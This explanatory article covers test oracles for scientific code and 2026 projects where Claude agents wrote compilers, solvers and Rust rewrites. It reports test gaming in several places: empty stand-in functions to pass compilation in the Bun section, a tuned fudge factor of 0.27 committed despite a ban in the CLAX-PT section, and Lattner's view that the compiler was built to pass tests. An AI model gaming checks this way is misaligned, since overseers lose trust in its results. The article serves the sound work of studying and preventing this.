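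Dimensional analysis checks that both sides of an equation have the same units. It catches a speed added to a distance, but it can't detect a missing factor of 2 or π, which has no units. Many physics programs also measure speeds relative to the speed of light, which makes speed a pure number and the check much less effective.

Limiting cases are special inputs for which theory gives the answer. When the sun is below the horizon all day, every reaction driven by sunlight should stop. Testing that limit would have found the polar winter fault in the invented project without running the Fortran program. But according to *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020), exact solutions cover only a small part of the situations in which people use such a code. Simple cases also tend to switch off the complicated terms where mistakes are likely.

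A metamorphic relation describes how the output should change when the input changes. Barr and colleagues give the exponential function as an example. Whatever the value of e<sup>0.3</sup>, multiplying it by e<sup>−0.3</sup> must give 1, so a tester can check a program at 0.3 and −0.3 without knowing either answer. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) explains that this approach is appealing because relations between outputs are often easier to predict than the outputs themselves. However, finding good relations takes a lot of work and knowledge of the subject.

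One way to test a cosmology program is to double the primordial amplitude, which sets the strength of the initial density variations in the universe. Because the equations for small variations are linear, this doubles the unlensed spectra if all other parameters stay the same. Unlensed spectra are those calculated before the program accounts for the way matter bends light on its way to us. The amplitude also affects the amount of bending, so the lensed spectra do not exactly double, and a correct program would fail the same test on them.

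A program can satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be wrong. For example, a program that computes 2<sup>x</sup> instead of e<sup>x</sup> passes the exponential test. Boltzmann solvers typically bring in the primordial amplitude near the end of the calculation, so the doubling test would miss almost any error in recombination or another early stage. Still, *Testing Scientific Software* reports a case in which metamorphic tests of programs for partial differential equations (equations for quantities that vary in space and time) found faults that tests at special values could not.

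### Order of convergence and manufactured solutions

Numerical methods divide space or time into steps, and theory predicts how quickly the error should shrink as the steps get smaller. For a method of order p with step size h, the error is roughly a constant times h<sup>p</sup>. Halving the step therefore divides the error by 2<sup>p</sup>. A tester can measure the error at both step sizes and work out the observed order:

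p = log<sub>2</sub>(e<sub>h</sub> / e<sub>h/2</sub>)

Suppose a method is meant to be second order, but halving the step reduces the error only from 4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. The ratio is 2, so the observed order is 1. A working second-order method would have reduced the error to 1 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. Both errors would pass a tolerance of 0.1%, but something is wrong, perhaps a cruder formula at the edge of the grid.

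The formula holds only when the steps are small enough, but not so small that rounding error dominates. *OpenSBLI* (2016), a paper on software that generates fluid solvers, reports tests of methods from second to twelfth order. The twelfth-order results contained an anomaly that probably came from rounding. At that order, each halving of the step size should divide the error by 4,096, so a program reaches the limit of 64-bit precision after very few halvings.

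Measuring the error also requires a known solution. Comparing runs at successive step sizes can show how fast a program converges, but not whether it converges to the right answer, as CAMB's stable but inaccurate spectrum showed.

The method of manufactured solutions gets around this by changing the problem to fit a chosen answer. An example is the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = k ∂²u/∂x², where u is temperature and k determines how fast heat spreads. The tester picks a formula for u, such as e<sup>−t</sup> sin x, whether or not it solves the equation. Substituting this formula gives −e<sup>−t</sup> sin x on the left side and −k e<sup>−t</sup> sin x on the right. Adding an artificial heat source of (k − 1) e<sup>−t</sup> sin x to the right side makes them equal.

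The chosen formula is now an exact solution of the modified equation. The tester adds the same source to the program, runs it on finer and finer grids, and measures the order of convergence. If the code uses k/2 by mistake, its answer approaches a different function, so the error stops shrinking and the observed order falls towards zero.

The formula must exercise the terms under test. If u = x, the second derivative is zero, so the program gets the right answer whatever value of k it uses. For this reason, *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* recommends smooth functions whose derivatives are generally nonzero.

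*A hybrid discrete exterior calculus and finite difference method for anelastic convection* (2023) applied the method to a solver for convection in spherical shells and found close to the expected second-order accuracy for both velocity and entropy. The paper calls the order-of-accuracy test the most rigorous criterion for accepting a code. According to Salari and Knupp, in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, the procedure can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. They also ran blind tests to find out which mistakes it can expose.

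A manufactured-solution test cannot expose a mistake in code it does not run, or a slow algorithm that gives the right answer. It also cannot show that the scientist chose the right equations. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), on a toolkit for simulating plasmas, describes code verification as purely mathematical and separate from testing whether a model explains experiments. If an agent misreads a paper and derives both the program and the artificial source term from the same wrong equation, the test will pass.

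### A constant tuned to pass a test

Suppose a program needs a quantity that equals m², where m is a dimensionless parameter with a fiducial value of 0.3. The agent doesn't know this law, so it writes a × m and adjusts the constant a until the test at m = 0.3 passes. That happens at a = 0.3, because 0.3 × 0.3 equals 0.3².

The relative error of this code is |0.3/m − 1|. It is zero at the fiducial point, m = 0.3, so a scientist who tests only there would see perfect agreement. At m = 0.33, the code computes 0.099 instead of 0.1089, an error of about 9%, and at m = 0.6 its result is half the correct value. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the code passes only if m lies between about 0.2997 and 0.3003.

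| Oracle | Catches the fault? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value or reference at m = 0.3 | No | Both formulas give 0.09 |
| Reference at m = 0.33 | Yes | The results differ by 9% |
| Earlier version with the same formula | No | Old and new results are identical |
| Fixed-point test | No | The program can settle into a steady state with the wrong law |
| Conservation law | Usually not | A wrong rate can leave the total unchanged |
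| Dimensional analysis | No | Neither m nor a has units |
| Limit as m approaches zero | Only if the test measures how fast the result shrinks | Both formulas reach zero, but m² does so faster |
| Doubling m | Yes | The result doubles when it should quadruple |
| Manufactured solution with m = 0.3 | No | The wrong term has the right value |
| Manufactured solution with another value of m | Yes | The error does not vanish on finer grids |

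The doubling test works even if it starts from m = 0.3, and it needs no reference program, but someone must know that the quantity should grow as the square of m. It would also accept 2m², which quadruples when m doubles but is always twice too large. The fiducial test rejects 2m². For any formula of the form c × m<sup>n</sup>, the doubling test determines the power n and the fiducial test determines the factor c, so using both catches errors that either would miss alone.

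It is better to vary the parameters, or to add a test that relies on different knowledge, because more tests at the fiducial point would not help.

### What the oracles caught in TinyMonOS

*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) examines how oracles worked during one long agent project. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a small operating system, along with the assembler, C compiler and linker that turn its source code into a running program. Monperrus set the goals, answered the agent's questions and wrote no code. The agent finished the operating system 35 minutes after the plan was approved, and the tools took 6.2 hours of agent activity.

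The paper distinguishes three kinds of oracle. One kind, expected-output tests, compared results with values the agent had worked out in advance. One such test started the whole system, typed commands and checked the text that came back. Another kind, differential tests, compared the agent's tools with existing ones while those were still in use. For example, part of the linker's output had to match a standard tool's output byte for byte.

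The remaining oracle was a fixed-point test. An existing compiler, normally GCC, built the first version of the agent's tools. That version compiled the same source code to produce a second version, which compiled it again to produce a third. The agent accepted the result only if the second and third versions were identical. A compiler can pass this test and still mistranslate something that its own source code never uses. The test of the whole operating system covered some of those cases.

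The agent ran its scripted oracles 125 times. Of these runs, 23 failed and ten more ended without a verdict, typically because something hung or crashed. To count the defects, Monperrus had ten other agents read the full transcript and quote their evidence, which a script then checked.

| Where the defect was | Number |
|---|---|
| The operating system and its tools | 113 |
| The oracles and the programs that ran them | 12 |
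| The surrounding environment | 2 |
| Total | 127 |

Of the 113 defects in the system itself, 45 were silent, meaning that they produced wrong output, a hang or corrupted data without an error message. In one, the compiler confused the backspace character with the letter b, so typing b in a command deleted the previous character. An oracle that checks only for error messages would miss such defects. Only 59 of the 113 appear in a Git commit message, so a scientist who followed the project through those messages would have missed nearly half of them.

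One defect stayed hidden because the compiler used the same wrong formula to calculate array positions when writing and reading. The agent's test wrote values to an array and read them back, so it passed. The fault appeared only when a program read an array that the Linux kernel had written. A mistake can stay hidden in the same way in a scientific program that saves and reloads its own data.

The faults in the oracles were in some ways worse. Some of the agent's improvised checks printed a success message after an earlier step had failed, which misled the agent about the cause of a problem. In other cases the test equipment could not detect a healthy system's output, so the agent looked for a fault that did not exist.

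The defect counts in Monperrus's study support a somewhat weaker claim than its conclusion that an agent is only as good as its oracles. Scripted oracle runs first revealed only 25 of the 127 defects. Another 40 showed up when the agent tried to build the software, and the agent found 34 by reading its own code, often while investigating a nearby failure. The study also covers only one session with one model, and a compiler can meet a byte-for-byte standard that most numerical programs cannot.

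### Why agents put more strain on an oracle

A test checks a sample of a program's behaviour. If the author wrote the program without regard to that sample, passing is good evidence that the rest is correct. The evidence weakens when the author keeps changing the program until it passes. People do this too, but an agent can make hundreds of attempts overnight, and it sees the size of the error each time.

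Even blind repetition makes a false pass much more likely. Suppose a wrong version of some code has a 2% chance of passing a test. If the first version passes, the result is fairly strong evidence in its favour. But if the agent tries 100 unrelated wrong versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. An agent that reads the results and adjusts a constant to fit them will reach a passing version much sooner. It can do this without intending to deceive, because it was instructed to reduce the error and tuning the constant does that.

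One remedy is to keep some tests out of the agent's reach and choose new parameters for each check. If a script picks m at random between 0.1 and 0.5, the tuned formula has about a 0.15% chance of passing a single test. A fixed set of hidden tests is weaker, because the agent learns a little about those tests from every result.

Tests that the agent writes itself have a different weakness, which is that they can repeat its mistakes. If the agent wrongly believes that the law is 0.3 × m, it will write a test that expects 0.099 at m = 0.33, and code that uses the same law will pass. More tests of this kind would not reveal the error. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) therefore classifies oracles by the source of their authority, meaning what a tester could cite to defend a verdict. An oracle derived from the current code can detect later changes but not a bug that is already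 there.

The same reasoning applies to a second agent. An independently developed program is a strong reference, but programs written by the same model may share its misunderstandings. Mughal and Bilal support this ranking with a conceptual argument and did not measure error rates. Only one of the 83 studies they reviewed concerned scientific or numerical software.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Research Agents* that results from AI research systems are easier to trust when something other than the model, such as a proof checker or a physical measurement, determines what counts as success. None of the language-model systems they examined had demonstrated an externally validated oracle inside a fully closed research loop. Their sample was small and consisted mostly of AI research, where a system often has to judge an open-ended claim. A numerical solver is easier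 to check when there is a reference implementation to compare it with.

A scientist can also test the oracle itself. Monperrus recommends running it on a system known to work, to make sure it can pass. In mutation analysis, the tester instead plants faults in a program and counts how many the tests detect. For instance, replacing m² with 0.3 × m in a correct program would show whether a test suite depends too heavily on the fiducial point. In the review by Mughal and Bilal, 38 of the 83 studies reported tests that were too weak or missing, but only 13 used mutation analysis to check whether their oracles caught faults.

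## Demonstrations by developers: a cosmology solver, a C compiler and large rewrites

In 2026, developers published detailed accounts of four large projects in which agents wrote nearly all the code: the cosmology solver, a C compiler, and rewrites of two widely used programs, Bun and the software behind GitHub's Copilot agent. All four writers have an interest in the outcome. Three work at Anthropic, whose models wrote the code, and the fourth works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

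A working program is good evidence that agents can do such a task, and the bill shows roughly what it costs. But scientists can't learn from either how often agents fail at it, because the developers chose their own projects and developers rarely write about failed runs. If ten people tried the same kind of project and only one got a working program, readers would probably hear only about the success.

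### A differentiable Boltzmann solver

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote CLAX, a type of cosmology program called a Boltzmann solver. A Boltzmann solver starts from a few numbers that describe a universe, such as its density of dark matter. It treats the small variations in density after the Big Bang as a sum of waves of different lengths, and solves a set of coupled equations to follow how each wave evolves. It combines the results into the spectra of the microwave background, which cosmologists compare with data from surveys such as Planck to find the input numbers that fit best.

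With an ordinary solver, that search is largely trial and error and can take many thousands of runs. A differentiable solver also computes the slope of the spectrum with respect to each input, and the fitting program uses these slopes to determine which way to adjust the inputs. Scientists can estimate the slopes with an ordinary solver by changing one input at a time and rerunning it, but this takes at least one extra run per input and introduces numerical error. Mishra-Sharma had CLAX written in JAX, a Python library that derives the slopes from the code and can run on graphics processors.

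Mishra-Sharma set the target of 0.1% agreement with CLASS because CLASS and CAMB agree to about that level. An error of 0.5% would be five times the usual disagreement, so a cosmologist would reasonably blame the new program.

Claude worked from scratch for a few days and reached what Mishra-Sharma calls sub-percent agreement across the solver's various outputs. This fell short of the prompt for the Ralph loop, which asked for 0.1% across the entire parameter range. CLAX still doesn't match CLASS acceptably in every regime.

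The post plots how the errors shrank during the project, but Claude made the plot afterwards, when Mishra-Sharma asked it to reconstruct the accuracy of the main spectra. The check would be stronger if someone else ran the saved versions of CLAX against CLASS, using parameters that the agent had never seen.

For part of the run, Claude tested the code only at the fiducial point. A constant tuned to fit that point, like the one in the m² example, would then have passed every test. Claude also lost hours to elementary bugs. Mishra-Sharma knew the science only in outline and deliberately gave little direction, to see how far an agent could get with a non-expert in charge. Some of those lost hours are therefore due to the experiment's design, since an expert glancing at the commits once a day might have saved them. The commits read "like lab notes from a fast, hyper-literal postdoc", and Mishra-Sharma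 learned a surprising amount of cosmology from them.

Mishra-Sharma estimated that the solver would have taken a researcher months or years, which matches the time expert groups had spent on differentiable solvers in JAX with only some of the features of CLASS. But the comparison is between finished human projects and a solver that isn't ready for production. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% in every regime could take a large share of the total effort, because the remaining errors are small and hard to trace.

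### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In February 2026, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described a much larger project. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel. They wrote about 100,000 lines in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000 in total.

Each agent worked in its own isolated container without internet access. A loop much like Huntley's started a new session whenever the last one ended. No agent managed the others. Each session picked whatever seemed the most obvious next problem, and the agents coordinated only through files in a shared Git repository.

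Locks kept two agents from working on the same task. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to the `current_tasks` folder. If another agent had already claimed that task, Git rejected the second claim because the second agent's copy of the repository was out of date. The second agent then had to fetch the latest version, which contained the other agent's lock, and choose a different task. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, pushed its work and removed the lock.

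Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, reasoning that an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. The test program printed at most a few lines, to avoid filling the context window, and wrote the details to a log file. Each error in the log had the word ERROR and its cause on the same line, so an agent could find every failure with one search.

Claude also can't tell how much time is passing and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run, so if a test that had passed began to fail, something had broken. Different agents had different samples, which covered more of the tests but still left gaps at any one moment. If 16 agents each draw 10% of the tests independently, about 19% of the tests are in no agent's sample (0.9<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.19).

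Some agents had permanent roles. One merged duplicate code, a problem Huntley had also run into. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the programs it produced, and the documentation. Another criticised the design as an experienced Rust developer would and reorganised the code.

### How GCC split one failure into many

At first, hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, so each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis. This division of labour failed with the Linux kernel, because compiling it was a single task. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have.

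Carlini solved this with GCC, the standard compiler on Linux. A compiler turns each source file into a separate file of machine code, and the linker joins them. GCC and the new compiler follow the same conventions, so a single kernel can contain files from both. The new test worked roughly like this:

1. A script picks a random set of kernel files for the new compiler. GCC compiles all the rest.
2. The script builds the kernel and tries to run it. If it works, the agent can rule out that set and try another.
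3. If the kernel fails, the script gives some of the files in the set back to GCC and builds the kernel again. If the failure disappears, the trouble was in the files that went back. If it remains, the trouble is in the files that stayed.
4. The script repeats this until only a few files are left, and the agent works out what the compiler does wrong with them.

As in the sixteen-stage example, halving the set each time finds a single bad file, after six more builds if the set has 64. Another agent with a different random set will probably find a different bug, so all 16 agents can work at once. The method only requires that the kernel works when GCC compiles all of it, so nobody needs to know what the machine code for any file should look like.

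The method assumes that a bad file causes a failure by itself, but some pairs of files worked separately and failed together. To find these pairs, Carlini used delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing case until only those needed for the failure remain.

### When several agents help

Mishra-Sharma contrasts the compiler, which suited many agents, with the solver, which suited one. The trouble with the kernel qualifies that contrast, because it suggests that the kind of program matters less than whether its failures can be separated. The compiler work was easy to divide among agents while there were hundreds of independent tests. It stopped being easy when there was one big test, and became easy again once GCC could do most of the compiling.

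A solver that can be tested only on its final spectrum poses the same problem as the kernel. Suppose an error in the recombination stage makes the spectrum 0.4% too high. An agent responsible for the last stage sees the error in its output and adjusts its own code to compensate. When a second agent later corrects recombination, the spectrum becomes 0.4% too low, so the correct fix fails the test. A single agent that traces the error back through the whole chain is less likely to introduce a compensating error.

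To use more agents on a solver, a group could borrow Carlini's trick and feed intermediate results from CLASS into the later stages of the new program. One agent could then work on those stages with a recombination history known to be good, while another worked on recombination. Both programs would need to use the same gauge and units for the data they exchange, and someone would have to write the code connecting them. The final test would still have to run the new stages together, since errors can also arise between them.

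### How good the compiler was

Carlini reports that the finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, and could compile the game Doom. It still needed GCC to compile some of the code that runs early in startup on ordinary PCs, because Linux limits that code to 32 kilobytes and the new compiler's version was over 60. The compiler's own assembler and linker were buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's.

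Near the end, new features began to break existing ones. Carlini added a system to test every commit and set stricter rules against breaking working code, but later features and fixes still frequently caused regressions. Determined attempts to remove the remaining limitations did not fully succeed, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

This account is more informative about failure than most, because Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. A scientist who saw only the test results would have considerably overestimated this compiler.

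Three days after Carlini's post, *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reported an independent trial. The new compiler processed all 2,844 C files in one configuration of Linux 6.9 without an error, but the linker then failed with about 40,000 errors because the compiler had written some references between files incorrectly. Carlini's result may have differed because the demonstration used GCC's assembler for everything, while the trial apparently used it only for files already in assembly language. Users also found that the "hello world" example in the project's instructions failed on new installations of two common Linux systems because the compiler looked for some standard files in the wrong place.

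The trial also compiled SQLite, a widely used database program. The compiled program gave correct answers and passed all five crash tests, but it took over two hours to finish a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds when SQLite was compiled by GCC with optimisation switched off. That is 737 times slower, but a single query took 7,432 seconds, about 98% of the total. Without that query, the new compiler's version was roughly ten times slower.

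*CCC vs GCC* attributes the slow query to small inefficiencies that build up over about a billion steps. This can't be the full explanation, because making each step ten times slower makes the whole query only ten times slower, however many steps there are. The GCC version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, far too fast for a billion steps, so the two versions were almost certainly doing different amounts of work. Perhaps the compiler mistranslated the part of SQLite that looks values up in an index, and the database had to search the whole table each time. The answers would still be correct, so tests that compare only answers would miss the fault.

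In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the source code of Claude's compiler. He considers the project a milestone and compares it to a competent textbook compiler by a strong team of undergraduates. But some design choices suggested that Claude had worked towards passing tests instead of building general solutions. Lattner expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite, and found support for this in its list of reported bugs.

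InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter who questioned how much credit the agents deserve, because a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and rescue the agents when they all got stuck. Carlini's own account supports the point that the project needed human intervention, even though the agents ran unattended.

Another commenter objected that Claude had learned from the kind of code it was asked to reproduce. Lattner agrees that GCC and LLVM, the framework behind Clang, were clearly in the training data, and thinks Claude in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. He does not hold this against the project, since he learned from GCC while building Clang. For a scientist, though, it makes the project better evidence that Claude can convert a well-known public program than that it can implement a new numerical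 method that exists only in a group's unpublished notes.

### Bun: a million checks and nineteen regressions

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers had written 535,496 lines of it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust prevents many such mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated the whole program into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner, who created Bun and joined Anthropic when it bought Bun, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

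Bun's existing test suite was the main check. The suite is written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. On Linux, it makes nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Few scientific programs have a comparable test suite.

The second check was review by other copies of Claude. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they noticed that new code, which had compiled without errors, freed memory that another part of the program was still using.

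Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Within two minutes of starting the full run, agents sharing a directory began using Git commands that set aside or discarded each other's work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code, with 16 in each.

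The first complete translation did not work. Once Claude had sorted out circular dependencies, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among 64 agents as tasks. When told to get the code to compile, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins, an example of test gaming, which means satisfying a test in a way that defeats its purpose. Claude also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The behaviour stopped within a few hours.

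Sumner merged the new version once the full test suite passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were running and none had been skipped. Users and developers later found 19 regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, code inside a Zig `assert` always runs, but code inside Rust's `debug_assert!` is removed from the version that users receive. One of these checks contained code that a feature needed, so the feature worked during development but failed after release.

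Scientific languages have similar traps. In Fortran, 1/2 is 0 because dividing two integers discards the remainder, but in Python it is 0.5. An agent that copies a formula character by character from one language to the other can therefore change its value.

Another regression occurred because the agent had set a size to 64 as a placeholder, with a note to fill in the proper value later, where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Neither the tests nor the reviewers had caught it. Even a large test suite can miss a fault that appears only at larger scales than it tests, such as on a bigger simulation grid.

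Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, and Sumner says the developers have fixed them all. By July, the new version was also free of 128 bugs found in the old one. It was not yet Bun's standard release, but it was already widely used. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, searched an installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun.

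The project is weaker evidence that occasional oversight is enough, because Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents, reading their output and changing their instructions. He also knew the original program better than anyone, whereas a physicist who inherits a Fortran program from a retired colleague starts with less knowledge of the code.

### GitHub's Copilot software

Rewrites have a reputation for overrunning. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that developers keep adding features to the old program during the rewrite, and the new one has to match them. A rewrite estimated at nine months can take two years. Bun's rewrite finished too quickly for this to matter much. GitHub avoided the problem by replacing its program gradually while people kept using it.

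*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes rewriting the software that runs Copilot's sessions, tools and calls to language models. The original was in TypeScript, and the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the work cost around $120,000 in model use and took roughly three weeks of Toub's time over about three and a half months. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

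The agents replaced one component at a time, each through a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the program. A bridge between the two languages, similar to those in the Fortran conversion described earlier, let old and new components run together. GitHub published 135 releases during the work, so users were running partly converted versions throughout, and a fault in a new component could be found within days.

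The old program therefore served as the specification, and automated tests, human reviewers and everyday use served as checks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests. If they contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, too many for a reviewer to read closely. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. Jovanović also considers GitHub's claim that "just one engineer" did the port true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other languages.

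Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss behaviour in an old system that no document or test records. Daily use by many people will expose much of what they miss in a commercial product, but a research code may have only five users, and they can mistake a wrong result for a discovery.

A smaller port used a stricter check. Willison quotes a developer of the Ladybird web browser who used Claude Code and Codex to convert part of its JavaScript engine to Rust. The developer chose what to convert and in what order, gave the agents hundreds of small prompts, and required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks. The Bun agents wrote about thirty times as much in less time, with a looser check and far less human direction.

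### What the projects cost

The compiler cost about 20 cents per line of finished code. Bun's rewrite cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices for about 780,000 lines, or 21 cents a line. GitHub's rewrite cost about 15 cents a line. At these rates, a 10,000-line solver would cost $1,500 to $2,100.

That estimate could easily be too low for numerical work, where an agent may spend a whole night on a single sign error. The figures also leave out people's time, including the days Sumner spent watching the agents and the effort Carlini put into tests. For a research group, the largest omission may be the work of writing a test suite. Bun's developers already had one when the rewrite began, but a group whose old Fortran program has hardly any tests would have to write them first.

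## Two physics codes whose errors were recorded

The physicists who supervised two cosmology projects in 2026 recorded the mistakes made along the way and who noticed them.

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the construction of CLAX-PT, a module that predicts how galaxies cluster. *spectroxide* (Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma, 2026) presents a solver of the same name for slight distortions in the spectrum of the cosmic microwave background. Claude Code programmed both. CLAX-PT had an established program to match, while spectroxide had only formulas and published results to check against. This difference affected which errors the tests missed.

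### CLAX-PT and its reference program

CLAX-PT builds on CLAX, the differentiable solver that Claude wrote for Mishra-Sharma. CLAX treats variations in the density of matter as small. Gravity makes them grow until they start to affect one another, and CLAX-PT calculates the first correction for this, called one-loop perturbation theory. An error of even 1% can bias the properties of the universe that cosmologists infer from galaxy surveys. The reference implementation is CLASS-PT, an extension of CLASS.

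The 57 sessions that Nguyen supervised over 12 working days in spring 2026 produced about 2,100 lines of code. The set-up followed Carlini's compiler project. Tests against CLASS-PT were written before the code, a changelog carried notes between sessions, and the tests printed at most 20 lines. Several sessions could investigate rival explanations of a bug at the same time, each in its own copy of the code. Nguyen also barred the agent from using "fudge factors", meaning corrections tuned until a test passes, and required the tests to compare the new code with CLASS-PT at several sets of cosmological parameters.

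Nguyen recorded 15 events that needed a fix or a decision. The agent resolved ten alone and two with a hint, and the remaining three required a physicist's judgement.

Most of the ten errors came from miscopying an algorithm or convention from the reference code, which is 14,000 lines of C. For example, the agent stored a matrix row by row, although the reference stored it column by column. After a test showed a clear discrepancy, the agent compared intermediate values until it found where the two programs diverged, and the fix was then simple. The two hints concerned results whose overall size was wrong. Nguyen noticed this, while the agent compared only the shapes of the curves.

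At the fiducial point, the finished module's largest error is 0.31% for the simplest curves and 1.43% for the most complicated one.

### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong design

The longest delay came from the way motion distorts maps of galaxies. Astronomers work out a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light as the universe expands. The galaxy's own motion towards or away from us also shifts its light, which distorts the map along the line of sight. Cosmologists therefore describe clustering with several curves. The monopole is the average over all directions, and the quadrupole and hexadecapole describe how clustering changes with direction.

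Sound waves in the early universe also left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a particular distance apart, which produces wiggles in the curves. Later movements of matter blur this distance and damp the wiggles by a factor of about e<sup>−k²Σ²</sup>, where k is larger for finer scales and Σ measures the blurring. In the distorted map, the blurring depends on direction. The formula Nguyen gives makes Σ² (1 + f)² times as large along the line of sight as across it, where f is the rate at which structure grows. At the epoch used in the tests, f is about 0.7, so the exponent is nearly three times as large along the line of sight.

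CLASS-PT contains two versions of the calculation, one with the same damping in every direction and one with damping that varies with direction. The agent found both early in the project without being told to look for them. It chose the simpler one, which was reasonable because the tests did not require the geometric corrections that the other version also handles.

When the damping is the same in every direction, it factors out of the average over direction, so the program can average everything else in advance, store the results in a table of coefficients, and multiply by the damping afterwards. When the damping varies with direction, it has to stay inside the average, and no fixed table gives the right answer at every scale.

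After the first 24 sessions, the three curves that ignore the galaxies' motion agreed with CLASS-PT to better than 1%, but the six that include it were wrong by 8% to 86%. For 33 sessions, the agent adjusted coefficients, added terms, changed integration methods and compared its tables entry by entry with the reference, but each correction improved one curve and made another worse.

Nguyen first told the agent, without giving any hints about the physics, that the design might be wrong, and asked it to consider whether the tables could represent the physics at all instead of tuning the numbers in them. The agent reaffirmed its design and kept tuning. It changed course only when Nguyen pointed out that the damping depends on direction, and then recognised that it needed the other version in CLASS-PT.

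Nguyen proposed calculating the clustering separately in a small set of directions, each with its own damping, and then averaging numerically. The agent implemented this in a single session. Errors fell from 8–86% to at most 1–2%, and four of the six curves immediately had errors below 1%.

It is unclear whether the agent needed the physics or only a pointer to the other version. Nguyen did not try a pointer alone, and acknowledges that a different agent with better retrieval might have found the right version unprompted. This matters for unattended runs because a harness can supply pointers but not physical insight. For instance, the agent could keep a list of rejected designs in the progress file, and the harness could prompt it to try one when progress stops.

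### The correction factor of 0.27

After the redesign, two quadrupole curves were still wrong by 1–2% near the scale of the wiggles. The agent traced the discrepancy to the simplest part of the calculation, which had this form:

P = P<sub>smooth</sub> + e<sup>−Σ²k²</sup> (1 + Σ²k²) P<sub>wiggle</sub>

The first term is the curve without its wiggles, and the second adds the damped wiggles. The agent multiplied the correction in brackets by an adjustable factor, α. It tried values from 0 to 1, found that 0.27 brought the largest error in all nine curves below 1%, and committed the change with every test passing.

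Nothing in the theory gives 0.27, and CLASS-PT has no such parameter. The theory has other free parameters, but each represents a particular physical effect. The error arose because this part of the program still used the same damping in every direction. The factor compensated for that only at the one set of parameters and the one epoch for which the agent had tuned it, and the predictions would have been wrong for any other set of parameters.

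This error is a tuned constant, like the one in the m² example. Tests at several parameter points should expose such a constant, but they missed this one, even though Nguyen reports that they had been in use since the project began. Nguyen does not explain why. The tests may not have covered the two quadrupoles, their tolerance may have been too loose, or nobody may have run them in time. The paper's abstract lists testing at diverse parameter points among the practices that proved critical, but the detailed account does not support that for this error.

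A limiting case exposed the factor instead. With α set to zero, errors rose above 1% in the curves that ignore galaxies' motion, although the agent had added α to fix two curves that include it. This suggested that α was compensating for a structural fault in the calculation. Nguyen then asked the agent what α corresponded to in the theory and whether it came from CLASS-PT. The agent correctly answered that it came from neither.

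The proper fix was three lines of code that moved this part of the calculation inside the average over directions. All nine curves then passed without any tuned number. The fix replaced the patch after only 50 minutes because a physicist was paying attention.

Nguyen suggests automating both checks. Before each commit, a script would set every tuned coefficient to a limiting value and rerun the tests, and the agent would have to state which physical quantity each new parameter represents. The script alone would not be enough, because removing a genuine physical term also increases the errors. It would flag coefficients whose origin someone should then check.

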